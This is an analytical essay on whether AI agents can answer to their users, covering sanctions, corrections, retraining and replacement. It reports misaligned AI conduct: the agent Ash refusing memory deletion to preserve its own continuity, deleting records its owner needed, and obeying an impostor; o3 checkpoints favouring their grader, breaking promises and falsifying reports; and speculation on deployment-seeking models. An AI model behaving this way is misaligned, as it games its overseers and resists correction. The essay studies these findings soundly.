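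Ash deleted the researchers' names, email addresses and research descriptions from its memory files. When Alex asked to inspect the main memory file, Ash refused to show all of it but offered a record of what it had removed. Alex then told it to delete the file. Ash offered to do so, then refused, calling the demand disproportionate, and Alex accused it of lying. Alex then told Ash to leave the Discord server. Ash agreed, and refused to respond to people uninvolved in the quarrel. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept replying whenever someone new addressed it.

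Ash's behaviour is hard to read as weighing a sanction. Giving in led to new demands and did not reduce the blame, so an agent that only wanted to escape Alex's blame would have had less and less reason to continue. Perhaps Ash expected each time that the next concession would be enough, as people in such quarrels often do. Shapira and colleagues think Ash confused making amends with obeying, and they trace this to training that favours helpfulness and responsiveness to people in distress.

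Alex had a fair complaint and could reasonably ask Ash to take the name down. But Ash did not act on Alex's behalf, and Chris, its owner, had the right to decide whether it stayed on the server. Chris was also worse off, because Ash had deleted records that Chris might later have wanted to ask about. After more than an hour, Chris stepped in and told Ash to stay, and Ash immediately agreed. So Ash did give Chris's word more weight than Alex's, but only once Chris had noticed what was happening.

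The same readiness to make amends could hurt the user with the $640 ticket. Suppose her AI agent asks the airline for a refund but gives the wrong booking number, and an airline employee scolds it for wasting the staff's time. An agent like Ash might apologise and drop the claim. People often want a representative to respond to blame for a real mistake, but in this case the user would lose her refund.

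Ash refused to give in on one point. When Alex offered forgiveness in return for deleting the whole memory file, Ash answered that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". It still refused when another agent argued that losing one's memory is not the same as dying. Shapira and colleagues describe Ash as treating the continuity of its identity as non-negotiable. That continuity looks like a goal that someone could threaten to frustrate.

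Another of their tests casts doubt on that. A researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and opened a new private channel with Ash, which accepted the name as proof of ownership. The researcher then got Ash to delete all of these files, including its memory and the description of its character. If Ash had a goal of preserving itself, that goal didn't stop it from complying once the request seemed to come from its owner.

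### Models that side with the grader

Models partway through training provide better evidence of a goal that sanctions could frustrate. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the developer intended, but the model might instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

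Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They could have told the model in its prompt what the grader wanted, but the model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test. They instead gave copies of the model some further training on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that took certain facts for granted. One copy learned that the grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. Another copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code, and Højmark and colleagues compared how often each used single quotation marks:

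gap = rate when the grader wants single − rate when the grader wants double.

If the first copy uses them in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties' preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the leadership's would have a negative gap. The two parties have to disagree because in early trials by Højmark and colleagues, when the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties shared it. A model might therefore have used single quotation marks to please its users.

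They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more strongly, whether the documents set it against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on some tests but small or uncertain on others. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed little over the run.

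Because quotation marks are trivial, Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its coding task only by using it. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were reversed. The early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

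In one respect, the late version behaved as the accountability view would want. Its beliefs about how it would be judged shaped its conduct, as Madison expected of politicians who face re-election, but the judge was the grader. A user who threatened such a model would influence it only if the model believed that her verdict affected its score, or took her for a kind of grader. The model followed the grader even when the developer wanted something else. Unlike the developer, a user ordinarily can't rewrite the grader.

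If sanctions influence an agent, it may answer to whoever scores it, and on Pitkin's wording that would count against calling it the user's representative.

How far the finding extends to products is less clear, because the o3 versions had no safety training and were not the ones OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues found a milder version of the tendency in gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model. Its average gap was 33 points on one of the style tests, and rose to 86 in a copy trained to cheat for higher scores. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning need not produce reward-seekers, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result.

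### Why training might spread such a trait

Nobody has to reward a trait deliberately for training to make it more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. Until now people have mostly argued about these pressures in words. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

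ΔT = Cov(w, T) / w̄.

Here T is how common the trait is, w is how strongly training reinforces a given attempt, and w̄ is its average over all attempts. The covariance Cov(w, T) is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to get more reinforcement than the rest.

Suppose that in half of its attempts a model first works out what the grader wants, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. The covariance between this trait and success is 0.05, and the average success rate is 0.5. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, one round raises the trait's share of attempts by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. A second round raises it to about 69%. Even if the trait started at 1% of attempts, it would pass 50% after twelve rounds. Real training is messier, but the example shows how a modest advantage adds up over repeated rounds.

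*Trait Hitchhiking* includes a simulation in which the reward depended on how good an action was, and the trait was only correlated with good actions. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative, closely matching the equation's predictions. So a developer could end up with a model that defers to its grader only because deferring tends to go with high scores.

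Attention to the grader could plausibly spread in this way because it helps with almost any task, whereas a trick for sorting lists helps only with sorting. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training reinforces widely applicable habits of thought in more circumstances. *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training lets reward-seeking prevail even if it was very rare at first. If that holds for real models, those with narrower training should show less reward-seeking. This could explain the result on Olmo 3, but nobody has yet established that it does.

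A goal other than getting a high score could spread. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes itself as speculation, suggests that a model might want to be deployed regardless of reward. Such a model might care little about a bad rating but a lot about losing its users.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

All of this evidence comes from what models do and say. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied the internal activity of one model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This activity takes the form of long lists of numbers, in which researchers can look for patterns that go with a particular idea. To find patterns for emotions, they used stories about characters experiencing an emotion, written without naming it or using its synonyms. They found a pattern for each emotion that also appeared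 in other contexts and influenced what the model then produced. They call these patterns functional emotions and don't claim that the model feels anything.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether such patterns represent emotions or only the vocabulary that surrounds them. In one of the original stories, about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story never uses the word "desperate" but contains many words that often occur near it. The critique replaced the language model with fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur together. Averaging these lists over a story was enough to identify the emotion, even on new topics and with the ban in place. Patterns derived from stories did somewhat better than those derived from the emotion words alone, so they may represent more than vocabulary. The critique used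 new stories, did not examine Claude and does not challenge the finding that the patterns influence the model's output.

That finding does not settle whether Claude feels anything. To predict what a frightened character will do next, a model needs a representation of fear that affects its predictions, and this would be true even if the model had no experiences. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, similarly explains that training pushes models to act like a character with human traits, and that they may develop machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. To tell whether that machinery involves feeling, we would need to know which kinds of machinery produce experience. Comparison with the brain can't easily answer this because, as Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* points out, it is debatable how much a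 language model's emotional computations can teach us about those of brains.

The finding matters for sanctions even if nobody settles that question, because a threat might activate a pattern that works like fear. Frightened people check their work more carefully but also hide their mistakes, so the pattern may not affect the model's choices in the way the user hopes.

### Feeling, goals and later conduct

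If caring about a sanction means feeling it as bad, these experiments do not help settle whether AI agents care. One would expect Ash's apologies and the motivation ratings from a model that has learned from human writing, whether or not it has experiences.

If caring about a sanction means having a goal that the sanction would frustrate, the late version of o3 is the best example of an AI agent that cares. It gave up honesty for a score, so the threat of a low score would probably have influenced it. There is much less evidence that a user's own threats work this way. If a user threatens to withdraw her agent's permission to buy tickets, she currently has little reason to expect it to check the refund terms more carefully. Researchers could test this by varying the severity and likelihood of the penalty and counting how often the agent checks.

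The agent Ash cared about being blamed, if caring means only acting differently afterwards, because it rewrote its own memory files within one conversation in response to blame. But what happened in one conversation did not always affect the next. Ash had marked the researcher posing as Chris as suspicious and refused their requests. When the researcher then opened a private channel, none of this carried over, and Ash treated them as if they had never met.

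## Correcting and retraining an AI agent

A correction can get lost between conversations, as Ash's suspicion of the impostor did. How long a correction lasts and whether it prevents the next mistake depend on which part of the agent it changes.

A correction, unlike a threat, can improve an agent that cares about nothing. That makes correction more useful to the user, but it is also a reason to doubt that correcting an agent means holding it to account.

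### Five kinds of correction

| Correction | Who can make it | What it changes | How long it lasts | Whether it reaches the cause of the lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rebuke in the conversation | The user, or anyone else who can write to the agent | The model's current input | Until the session ends, unless the software saves a note | Only if the model lacked what the rebuke tells it |
| An edit to memory or standing instructions | The user; the software also saves notes by itself, and the company writes its own instructions | The model's input in later sessions | Until someone changes or deletes it | If the cause was a missing or unclear instruction |
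| A narrower permission | The user or the company | Which of the model's requests take effect | Until someone widens it | No, but it can block the act |
| A rating sent to the developer | The user | Nothing in the agent | As long as the developer keeps it | Only if the developer acts on it |
| Retraining | The developer | The weights, for everyone who uses the model | Until the developer retrains or withdraws the model | If the cause lay in the weights |

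A rebuke is the quickest of these and the least durable, but some products now make its effect last longer. OpenAI offers personal agents called dots, which keep working between conversations. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about the user and learns how she likes to work. It may therefore save the point of a rebuke without her asking.

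Her control over what it saves is incomplete. Komando (2026) warns in *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you* that ChatGPT's summary of its memory may leave out things it remembers from past chats. Locking a chat hides it but does not remove anything ChatGPT had already remembered, according to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*.

A saved instruction can also last too long. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling an AI research tool to bring back only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material in the field then began to appear as preprints and company white papers, and the tool left it out for months. No error message appeared, because the tool was following its instruction. Illingworth eventually found the instruction by reading the memory file, and adds that asking the tool to state its rules would not have revealed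 it.

A user can narrow an AI agent's permissions without relying on the model to comply. Users of dots, OpenAI's AI agents, decide what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Purchases are controlled more strictly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), which announces a way for dots to pay, promises a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with, for example, a fingerprint, as Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026). OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

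Suppose an agent picks the wrong fare in four of every 100 bookings, and the user spots three of these mistakes when she approves the purchases. She buys only one wrong ticket, but the agent still makes four mistakes. If she starts approving purchases without reading them, she will pay for all four.

A user's rating changes the agent only if the developer acts on it. The developer may ignore it or pool it with other users' ratings, and OpenAI counts 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week. Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the user rates the booking on the day she makes it, before she has noticed the refund terms, she may reward the agent for finding a cheap fare. Training the model on many such ratings would make it more likely to buy non-refundable tickets.

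Retraining affects everyone whose agent runs on the model, including people who liked how their agents behaved before.

### Which correction would fix the flight booking

Each possible cause of the $640 purchase calls for a different correction.

If the software dropped the refund rule because the input was too long, a rebuke puts the rule back temporarily, but the next long session may push it out again. Writing the rule into memory again may not help, since the software could drop that too. Either the company has to repair the software, or the user needs something other than the model to check each payment against the rule before it goes out.

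If the search tool mislabelled the fare, scolding the model for ignoring the rule would be pointless. The user would do better to instruct the model to confirm the terms on the airline's own page before paying. This would not fix the tool, but it would make its errors less likely to cost her money.

If the model had both the rule and the right terms, the fault is in the weights. Stronger wording might outweigh the model's inclination towards low prices, and an approval step could catch the purchase. But only retraining could remove the inclination, and the user can't retrain the model.

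She usually won't know which of these happened. She could learn more by having the agent choose fares for ten imaginary trips without paying, some at the start of a fresh session and some at the end of a long one. If it makes mistakes only in long sessions, the software is probably dropping the rule. If it makes mistakes only with one airline, the problem is more likely in the search tool. Few people will run this test over one ticket. Most will rebuke the agent, add a rule and require approval for purchases, which is sensible because the approval step works whatever the cause.

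ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes, so she could also try to get her money back. But an airline that sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered has a good defence.

### Improvement as the aim of accountability

Some writers would say that accountability has served its purpose once a user successfully corrects her agent. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, set aside whether an AI truly has goals and ask which obligations it would be useful to assign to it. They call reform perhaps the most important function of sanctions. A sanction reforms an agent by giving it corrective feedback, so that it learns not to repeat its error.

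They compare the assignment of responsibility to credit assignment in machine learning. When a system with many parts fails, the training method has to identify which parts contributed and adjust them. An AI agent may combine a base model from one company with further training by another and data from a third. If nobody has settled which company should receive the error signal, responsibility becomes diffuse. The user who can't tell whether to blame the model or the search tool has a small version of this problem.

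Kun also thinks that accountability aims at better conduct, but he keeps corrections and sanctions apart. His diagram has one stage for sanctions and a later one for updates to the AI. He separates them because he regards reward and punishment only as tools for steering an actor towards good behaviour. In the diagram, the process can also go straight from a request for information, or from discussion, to an update.

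His example of accountability done well is an audit of pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants. Among other things, the auditors checked whether the company correctly tested its models against a US guideline that no group's hiring rate should fall below 80% of the rate for the most successful group. They agreed to give pymetrics 30 days to deal with any bad findings before publishing them. The company could therefore correct its software before it faced the only sanction, which was publicity.

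The example supports the idea that correction can be the purpose of the exercise, but it does not show that the software answered to anyone, since the auditors dealt with the company. Kun also insists that accountability requires a sanction, so he would not accept an update alone as a substitute. He has good reason, because developers routinely fix faults that nobody has complained about, and a phone maker does not hold a phone accountable by patching it.

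### Strawson's objective attitude

The best reason for thinking that correcting something differs in kind from holding it responsible is still the one P. F. Strawson gave in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson asked whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true, and he approached the question by looking at how people ordinarily react to each other. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but the contempt would make me feel a resentment that the accident would not. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness are responses to the good or ill will that people show us, and being open to such feelings about someone is part of having an ordinary human relationship with him.

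Strawson contrasts this involvement with what he calls the objective attitude. To take the objective attitude to someone is to see him as a case for treatment, or as something to manage, handle, cure or train. One can fear or pity a person seen in this way, but one cannot resent or forgive him. One can talk to him and even negotiate, but "you cannot reason with him", or at most one can pretend to.

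The contrast shows up in the pleas people make after an injury. Someone who says "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" excuses the act but still treats the man as fully responsible in general. Someone who says "he's only a child" means that we can't demand of him what we demand of adults. A user could make either sort of plea about the $640 ticket. If she learns that the search tool mislabelled the fare, she might say that the agent didn't know. If she says "it's only a program", she has stopped treating the agent as something that could be responsible for any purchase.

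Every correction in the table seems to belong with the objective attitude. Someone who edits a memory file, restricts a permission or retrains the weights is managing the agent or training it. Strawson's essay also contains a direct challenge to Leibo and colleagues. He thought that people who defend punishment and blame only as ways to regulate behaviour leave out the attitudes these practices express, which he considered vital. Treating a sanction as feedback also leaves out these attitudes.

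How much this matters depends on what the accountability view requires. Waldron's client could dismiss the realtor without resentment, and the realtor would still have been held accountable. So a user need not resent her AI agent to hold it to account. Strawson's remark about reasoning is harder to set aside. A principal who demands an account expects to be able to argue about it, and a correction that simply changes the agent's behavior involves no argument.

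### How far correcting a person is different

One might reply that people often mix the two attitudes. A manager whose travel agent keeps overlooking refund terms may tell him off and also send him on a course. Strawson says that the attitudes are profoundly opposed but do not completely exclude each other. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to work out how far one rules out the other, and why, but reports that he did not succeed. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson's own position as "avowedly consequentialist", which would mean that the good effects of holding people responsible are part of what justifies doing it. If she is right, wanting to improve someone's conduct does not show that one has stopped holding him responsible.

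Strawson's main example of mixing the two attitudes is the upbringing of young children. Parents can't take either attitude alone, because a child is not yet capable of full moral relationships but is becoming so. Their treatment of the child is a compromise that shifts toward how they would treat an adult, as the child gradually moves from practising moral relationships to taking part in them. Punishing a child is therefore both like and unlike punishing an adult.

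This helps an AI agent only if something similar happens to it. A parent who tells a child off for hitting her brother teaches her not to hit him, but also to understand complaints, answer them and make her own. An agent that never buys the wrong ticket again after twenty corrections has become better at booking flights, but it may be no better at taking part in an argument about what it did.

An agent that could recognise a correction as a criticism, and contest it when it was mistaken, would come closer to the human case. Suppose the user writes, "You ignored my rule again. Refundable only." The agent might reply that the cheapest refundable fare was $910, that last week she told it to spend no more than $700 on the trip, and that it should have asked her which mattered more. She might then withdraw part of the criticism or decide which rule comes first. Kun cites Brandsma and Schillemans,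 who study accountability in bureaucracies, for the point that such exchanges are valuable because the principal may learn to put her preferences into words and the agent may learn what she really wants. He also notes that they found very few studies in public administration that measure these discussions.

An agent could object fluently while only pretending to reason. A researcher could test for this by giving it fifty fair corrections and fifty mistaken ones, such as blame for a ticket it never bought. If it objected to forty of the mistaken corrections and five of the fair ones, its objections would depend largely on whether the criticism was right. If it objected to twenty of each, its objections would not help the user tell fair corrections from mistaken ones. An agent like Ash might object to hardly any of either kind.

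### Consequence reception

Hu and Rong (2026), in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, argue that a sanction or correction counts towards accountability only if it durably constrains what the agent does. They start from Bovens's picture of an actor and a forum that imposes consequences on it. The constraint requires what they call consequence reception, which occurs when a sanction on a system produces a lasting change in whatever generates its future behaviour. It is not enough to identify the system that did the harm or to send it a signal.

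Hu and Rong call the signal "pain", but they define pain by what it does and leave open whether the system feels anything. One of their examples comes from experiments in which people with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, played a gambling game. These patients could state the rules and predict the outcomes, but they kept making harmful choices. On Hu and Rong's reading, the patients understood the consequences but lacked the bodily signal they needed to act on that understanding. An AI agent could likewise correctly explain why it must not buy non-refundable tickets, and then buy one.

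A system can receive consequences, according to Hu and Rong, if it meets four conditions:

- **Boundary:** there is a distinct entity for the signal to protect, so that "harm to this agent" refers to something.
- **Accumulation:** signals build up over time in one persisting place, so that the agent that bears the sanction is recognisably the one that acted.
- **Consolidation:** passing signals turn into durable changes in the agent's structure.
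- **Substrate response:** the substrate, meaning whatever produces the agent's actions, behaves differently because of those changes.

Because of these conditions, *Sanction, Removal and Reason-Giving* does not treat a training update as enough. The update meets the condition of substrate response because it changes the weights, but the next round of training may overwrite it, and someone may keep running an unaltered copy.

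Hu and Rong say that the four conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for the standard theories of punishment to work, but what they require for each theory is less strict. They think deterrence and rehabilitation need all four, while retribution needs at least a boundary and accumulation. Incapacitation, which means preventing an offender from acting again, can work with weak consolidation because other people can enforce the restriction from outside. Narrowing an agent's permissions is such a restriction, and it works even if the agent learns nothing.

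Even deterrence may need less than they suppose. A driver who has never been fined for speeding will often slow down when he sees a camera, though no past sanction has changed him.

### The verdict on present agents

Hu and Rong conclude that current agents built on language models meet none of the four conditions.

They deny that these agents have a boundary because outsiders can so easily change how they behave. They cite simple attacks that overcame the safety training of every leading model tested, and experiments in which a trigger phrase set off hidden behaviour despite such training. This is the weakest part of their argument. The attacks show that people can manipulate the models, but con artists manipulate people too, and nobody concludes that the victim isn't a distinct person who can be harmed.

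"Sanction, Removal and Reason-Giving: Can an AI Agent Answer to Its User?" finds no accumulation because whoever runs an agent can clear its input, edit its memory or move that memory to another agent, while the weights stay fixed after release. It finds no consolidation because what looks like learning during use is only the input getting longer. Continued training is not an easy remedy, since it tends to damage what a model already knows. In research the paper cites, scores on knowledge tests fell to as low as 26%. On substrate response, the paper argues that telling a model about its punishment only adds text to its input, and the punishment disappears when someone removes that text.

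An agent with lasting memory is a better test of this verdict than a bare model. Imagine a dot that has worked for one user for six months. OpenAI gives each dot its own computer, and this one has accumulated notes about her. After the $640 ticket, she adds a note telling it to check the refund terms on the airline's own page, and it does so for its next thirty bookings. The correction is stored with others in one place, has lasted, and has changed what the agent does, so the agent appears to meet the last three conditions. One could also draw a boundary around the dot and its notes.

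Hu and Rong could answer that the weights are the same as before and that the lesson would disappear with the note. But they describe an agent as a composite of weights, prompts, tools, memory and credentials. On that description, changing the memory changes the agent, and they have no reason to treat the weights alone as what must respond. Leibo and colleagues, by contrast, take the agent to consist of its interaction history, its particular data, its tools and the code that connects them, and treat the base model as infrastructure. On their view, the user's note changes the agent itself, while retraining changes the infrastructure it runs on.

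Someone can delete the note, but who can delete it matters more. Ash could rewrite its own memory files, so it could have erased any correction Chris put there. Illingworth's rule lasted even though it was forgotten, and a user's corrections might outlast most lessons people learn at work if the software let only her change them.

Hu and Rong have a stronger case for separating accumulation from consolidation. Illingworth cites an Anthropic report on agent memory in which two models played *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which players win badges. One model kept 413 memory files and won one badge, while the other kept nine and won four. The models were different, so the number of files may not explain the gap, but 413 files evidently didn't guarantee much learning. A user's corrections could accumulate in the same way without making her agent any more careful.

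### Whether retraining closes the gap

Retraining answers the objection to notes, because a user can't remove a lesson from the weights by deleting a line of text. Even if released weights are static, as Hu and Rong claim, the developer can retrain the model later and release a new version. A complaint about refund terms might contribute to that version, and the change could be durable and effective.

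But retraining has little to do with the user's relation to her own agent. It alters the agents of everyone who uses the model, though only one agent bought the wrong ticket. The developer decides which complaints to act on and which behaviour to reward, and a later round of training for speed might make the model careless again. The user can't tell whether her complaint had any effect, because the model might have improved anyway.

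Agents may not always have static weights. SnipVote's *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a digest entry on a new paper, describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited them itself within hours on a single graphics processor. Its accuracy on unseen problems rose by 6.6 points, though self-editing damaged smaller models. A personal agent that revised its own weights after each complaint would come much closer to what Hu and Rong want. But the reported edits served accuracy rather than a user's judgment, and an agent that can edit its own weights might also be able to undo a correction.

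Hu and Rong also suggest building on the patterns for emotions that Sofroniew and colleagues found in Claude. Engineers would connect such patterns to an external signal that carries the sanction, and add a way for the model to keep learning. Hu and Rong allow that the patterns already give models with fixed weights a weak form of substrate response, which is hard to reconcile with their verdict that present agents have none. They also acknowledge that a system built to receive pain might suffer, and that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering. They say they are not arguing for building such systems. They claim that anyone who gives AI agents high-stakes work needs consequence reception, and that not deploying the agents is also an option.

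An agent could meet these conditions and still not answer to its user. For example, an email filter that learns from one person's clicks on a "not spam" button stores her clicks, permanently adjusts its settings and sorts her later mail differently. The only condition it might lack is a boundary, and adding one would hardly make it answerable to her, since it still couldn't tell her why it hid a message from her bank. Hu and Rong could accept this example as far as accountability goes, because they count being open to examination as a separate requirement. But it is harder to reconcile with their claim that the four conditions are enough for deterrence, because the filter doesn't take her future clicks into account when it sorts her mail.

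## Replacing an AI agent or switching to another

If an AI agent keeps buying the wrong tickets despite the user's corrections, she can stop using it. Removal is the main power voters have over politicians, and the client in Waldron's example has the same power over his realtor. Removal can work in two ways, only one of which depends on what the agent expects.

Removal is a sanction when the agent takes more care because it does not want to lose its role. Under the deterrence condition, losing the role must therefore matter to the agent. Removal is selection when it puts a better agent in the role, which works even if the outgoing agent doesn't mind or never finds out. For example, replacing an inaccurate thermostat with a good one is selection without any sanction.

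### Choosing the better prospect

Readers of Fearon's 1999 chapter have taken it to argue that voters cannot use elections both to punish poor performance and to choose the better candidate. *A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) summarises the argument. A voter who looks ahead always chooses the candidate she expects to do better from now on. The incumbent's past matters to her only as evidence about his future, so she has no reason to punish poor performance for its own sake. If she always punished it, she would sometimes vote out the better candidate.

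The same reasoning applies to the user. Suppose 70% of the AI agents available to her are good and get 5% of bookings wrong, while the rest are careless and get 40% wrong. She can't tell which kind she has, and her agent gets its first booking wrong. Out of 1,000 users in her position, 700 would have a good agent, and 35 of those would see an error on the first booking. The other 300 would have a careless agent, and 120 of those would see an error. So of the 155 users who see an error, 35, or about 23%, have a good agent.

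If she keeps the agent, she should expect an error rate of

0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 40% ≈ 32%.

If she picks a new one at random, she should expect

0.70 × 5% + 0.30 × 40% = 15.5%.

Replacing the agent roughly halves the errors the user can expect, whether or not the agent cares. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) derives the same rule for voters. A voter re-elects the incumbent only if, given her results, she is more likely than the challenger to be a good type.

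The same error can call for a different decision if the agent has a longer record. If the agent had made five correct bookings before the wrong one, the chance that it is good would be about 74%, compared with 70% for a new agent, so the user should keep it. If she had threatened to replace it after any error, she would have to break her word or make herself worse off. An agent that understood this would stop taking the threat seriously once it had a good record.

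A forward-looking user would also drop an agent that had never made a mistake if a better one came out. That would not be holding the agent to account, since accountability is about what the agent did.

### When the threat of replacement works

Aruoba and colleagues reply that selection and sanctions are compatible if good politicians are those who work hard without any threat. Poor results then suggest that the incumbent is not one of them, so a forward-looking voter removes him. A bad politician who wants to stay in office can foresee this and has a reason to work. In the flight example, a user whose agent has no record yet would gain by replacing it after an error, so her threat to replace it is believable.

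Aruoba and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the approval ratings of US governors to find out how much each effect matters. They estimate that 52% of governors work hard regardless, and that the chance of a second term gets 27% of the others to work hard during their first term. Compared with a one-term limit, allowing a second term made voters 4.2% better off, and about two-thirds of the gain came from discipline.

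The threat of replacement can also make bad agents harder to spot. If this threat led careless AI agents to cut their error rate from 40% to 15%, a user's expected error rate with a new agent would fall from 15.5% to 8%. But an error would be weaker evidence that the agent is bad, because the chance that it is good after a single error would be 44% instead of 23%. Ashworth and colleagues show that this happens when effort improves bad agents' results more than good agents' results. When effort helps good agents more, the two are easier to tell apart.

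So if an agent is indifferent to removal, the threat of removal won't discipline it, but its user can learn more from its record. If AI agents were like governors, discipline would be the larger of these two benefits.

*Replacement and Reputation*, by Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), considers what happens when voters can go on replacing politicians indefinitely. Good politicians always work, while opportunists want office but dislike effort. Voters see only an imperfect signal of whether the incumbent worked. When the signal is simply "pass" or "fail", the threat of replacement can keep opportunists working all the time only if

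δ ≥ κ / (p − (1 − p)(1 − κ)).

Here κ is the cost of effort as a share of what a term in office is worth, p is the chance that the signal is right, and δ is how much the politician values the next term relative to the present one. If κ is 0.3, δ has to be at least 0.36 when the signal is right 90% of the time, which is easy to meet, and at least about 0.94 when it is right only 60% of the time.

When the condition holds, every politician working in every term is one stable pattern of behaviour. But there are other stable patterns in which opportunists keep coming into office and shirking. In these, voters sometimes remove an incumbent with a better than average reputation because they expect an opportunist with such a record to relax.

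When the condition fails, voters cannot get opportunists to work all the time, but they eventually remove each one, until a good politician takes office and stays permanently. Kartik and colleagues call this paradoxical because good results are certain in the long run only where the threat of removal is too weak to discipline everyone.

This is encouraging for users of agents that threats cannot influence. The theorem does not strictly cover such agents, because Kartik and colleagues assume that being replaced is the worst outcome for a politician. Still, a careless agent that never tries to look careful will soon have a bad record. The model's other assumptions are a bigger problem, because none of them is safe to make about AI agents. They are that one politician's type reveals nothing about the next one's, that types never change, that a removed politician never comes back, and that replacing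 one has little downside.

### Mansbridge's selection model

A user could also put most of her effort into choosing well at the start. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Jane Mansbridge (2008) recommends this for politics, provided that the representative already wants what the constituent wants and has a reputation for competence and honesty that the constituent can verify. The constituent can then put relatively little effort into monitoring and sanctions. Selection is especially efficient when representatives face decisions that nobody can predict, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly.

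An AI agent that compares hundreds of fares in a minute is hard to monitor, and users delegate to it partly because they can't foresee every choice. But its reputation is easier to verify than a politician's in one respect, because a user can test the agent before relying on it, while a voter can't try out a candidate in office. A user who has the agent choose fares for 20 imaginary trips, and accepts it only if it makes three errors or fewer, will accept about 98% of good agents and fewer than 2% of careless ones.

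Such a trial is useful only if the agent behaves the same way afterwards. The late version of o3 changed its behavior to suit what it believed its grader rewarded. An agent like that might choose fares carefully when a task looked like a test and less carefully in ordinary use.

Choosing a well-disposed agent does not by itself make the agent answerable to anyone, and Mansbridge does not claim that it does. Her model also relies on explanation, which has the further use of letting principal and agent find out whether they still want the same things. A user who selects her agent well would therefore still need it to explain itself. Mansbridge also thinks some sanctions always remain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as describing a model with "selection at its core and sanctions at its periphery".

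### What exactly the user removes

In the worked example, replacing the agent was better because the new one had a 70% chance of being good. But if the new agent runs on the same model and the fault lies in the model's weights, it will have the same fault, and the user should still expect errors on 32% of bookings. If she thinks it 80% likely that the fault lies in the weights, she should expect errors on about 29%, so replacing the agent would hardly be worth the trouble.

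| What ends | What carries on | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A session | The memory, the instructions and the model | The user |
| The agent's memory | The model and the company's instructions | The user, if the product lets her, or the company |
| A model version | Often the product and the user's saved notes | The developer; the user can only pick among the versions on offer |
| The use of a product | The product, for everyone else | The user for herself; the company for everyone |

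If a long conversation pushed the refund rule out of the input, starting a new session is enough. If the memory contains a misleading note, clearing the memory removes it. If the model tends to choose low prices over refundable tickets, the user needs a different model, and switching products may not give her one, because competing products can run on the same model. A company can also put a new model into the same product, and the record the user has built up over 50 bookings then applies to the previous agent.

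Removal works as a sanction only if it falls on whatever has the goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this point in *How to Count AIs* with an example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, the law has to punish both, and Anna may confess to what Betty did.

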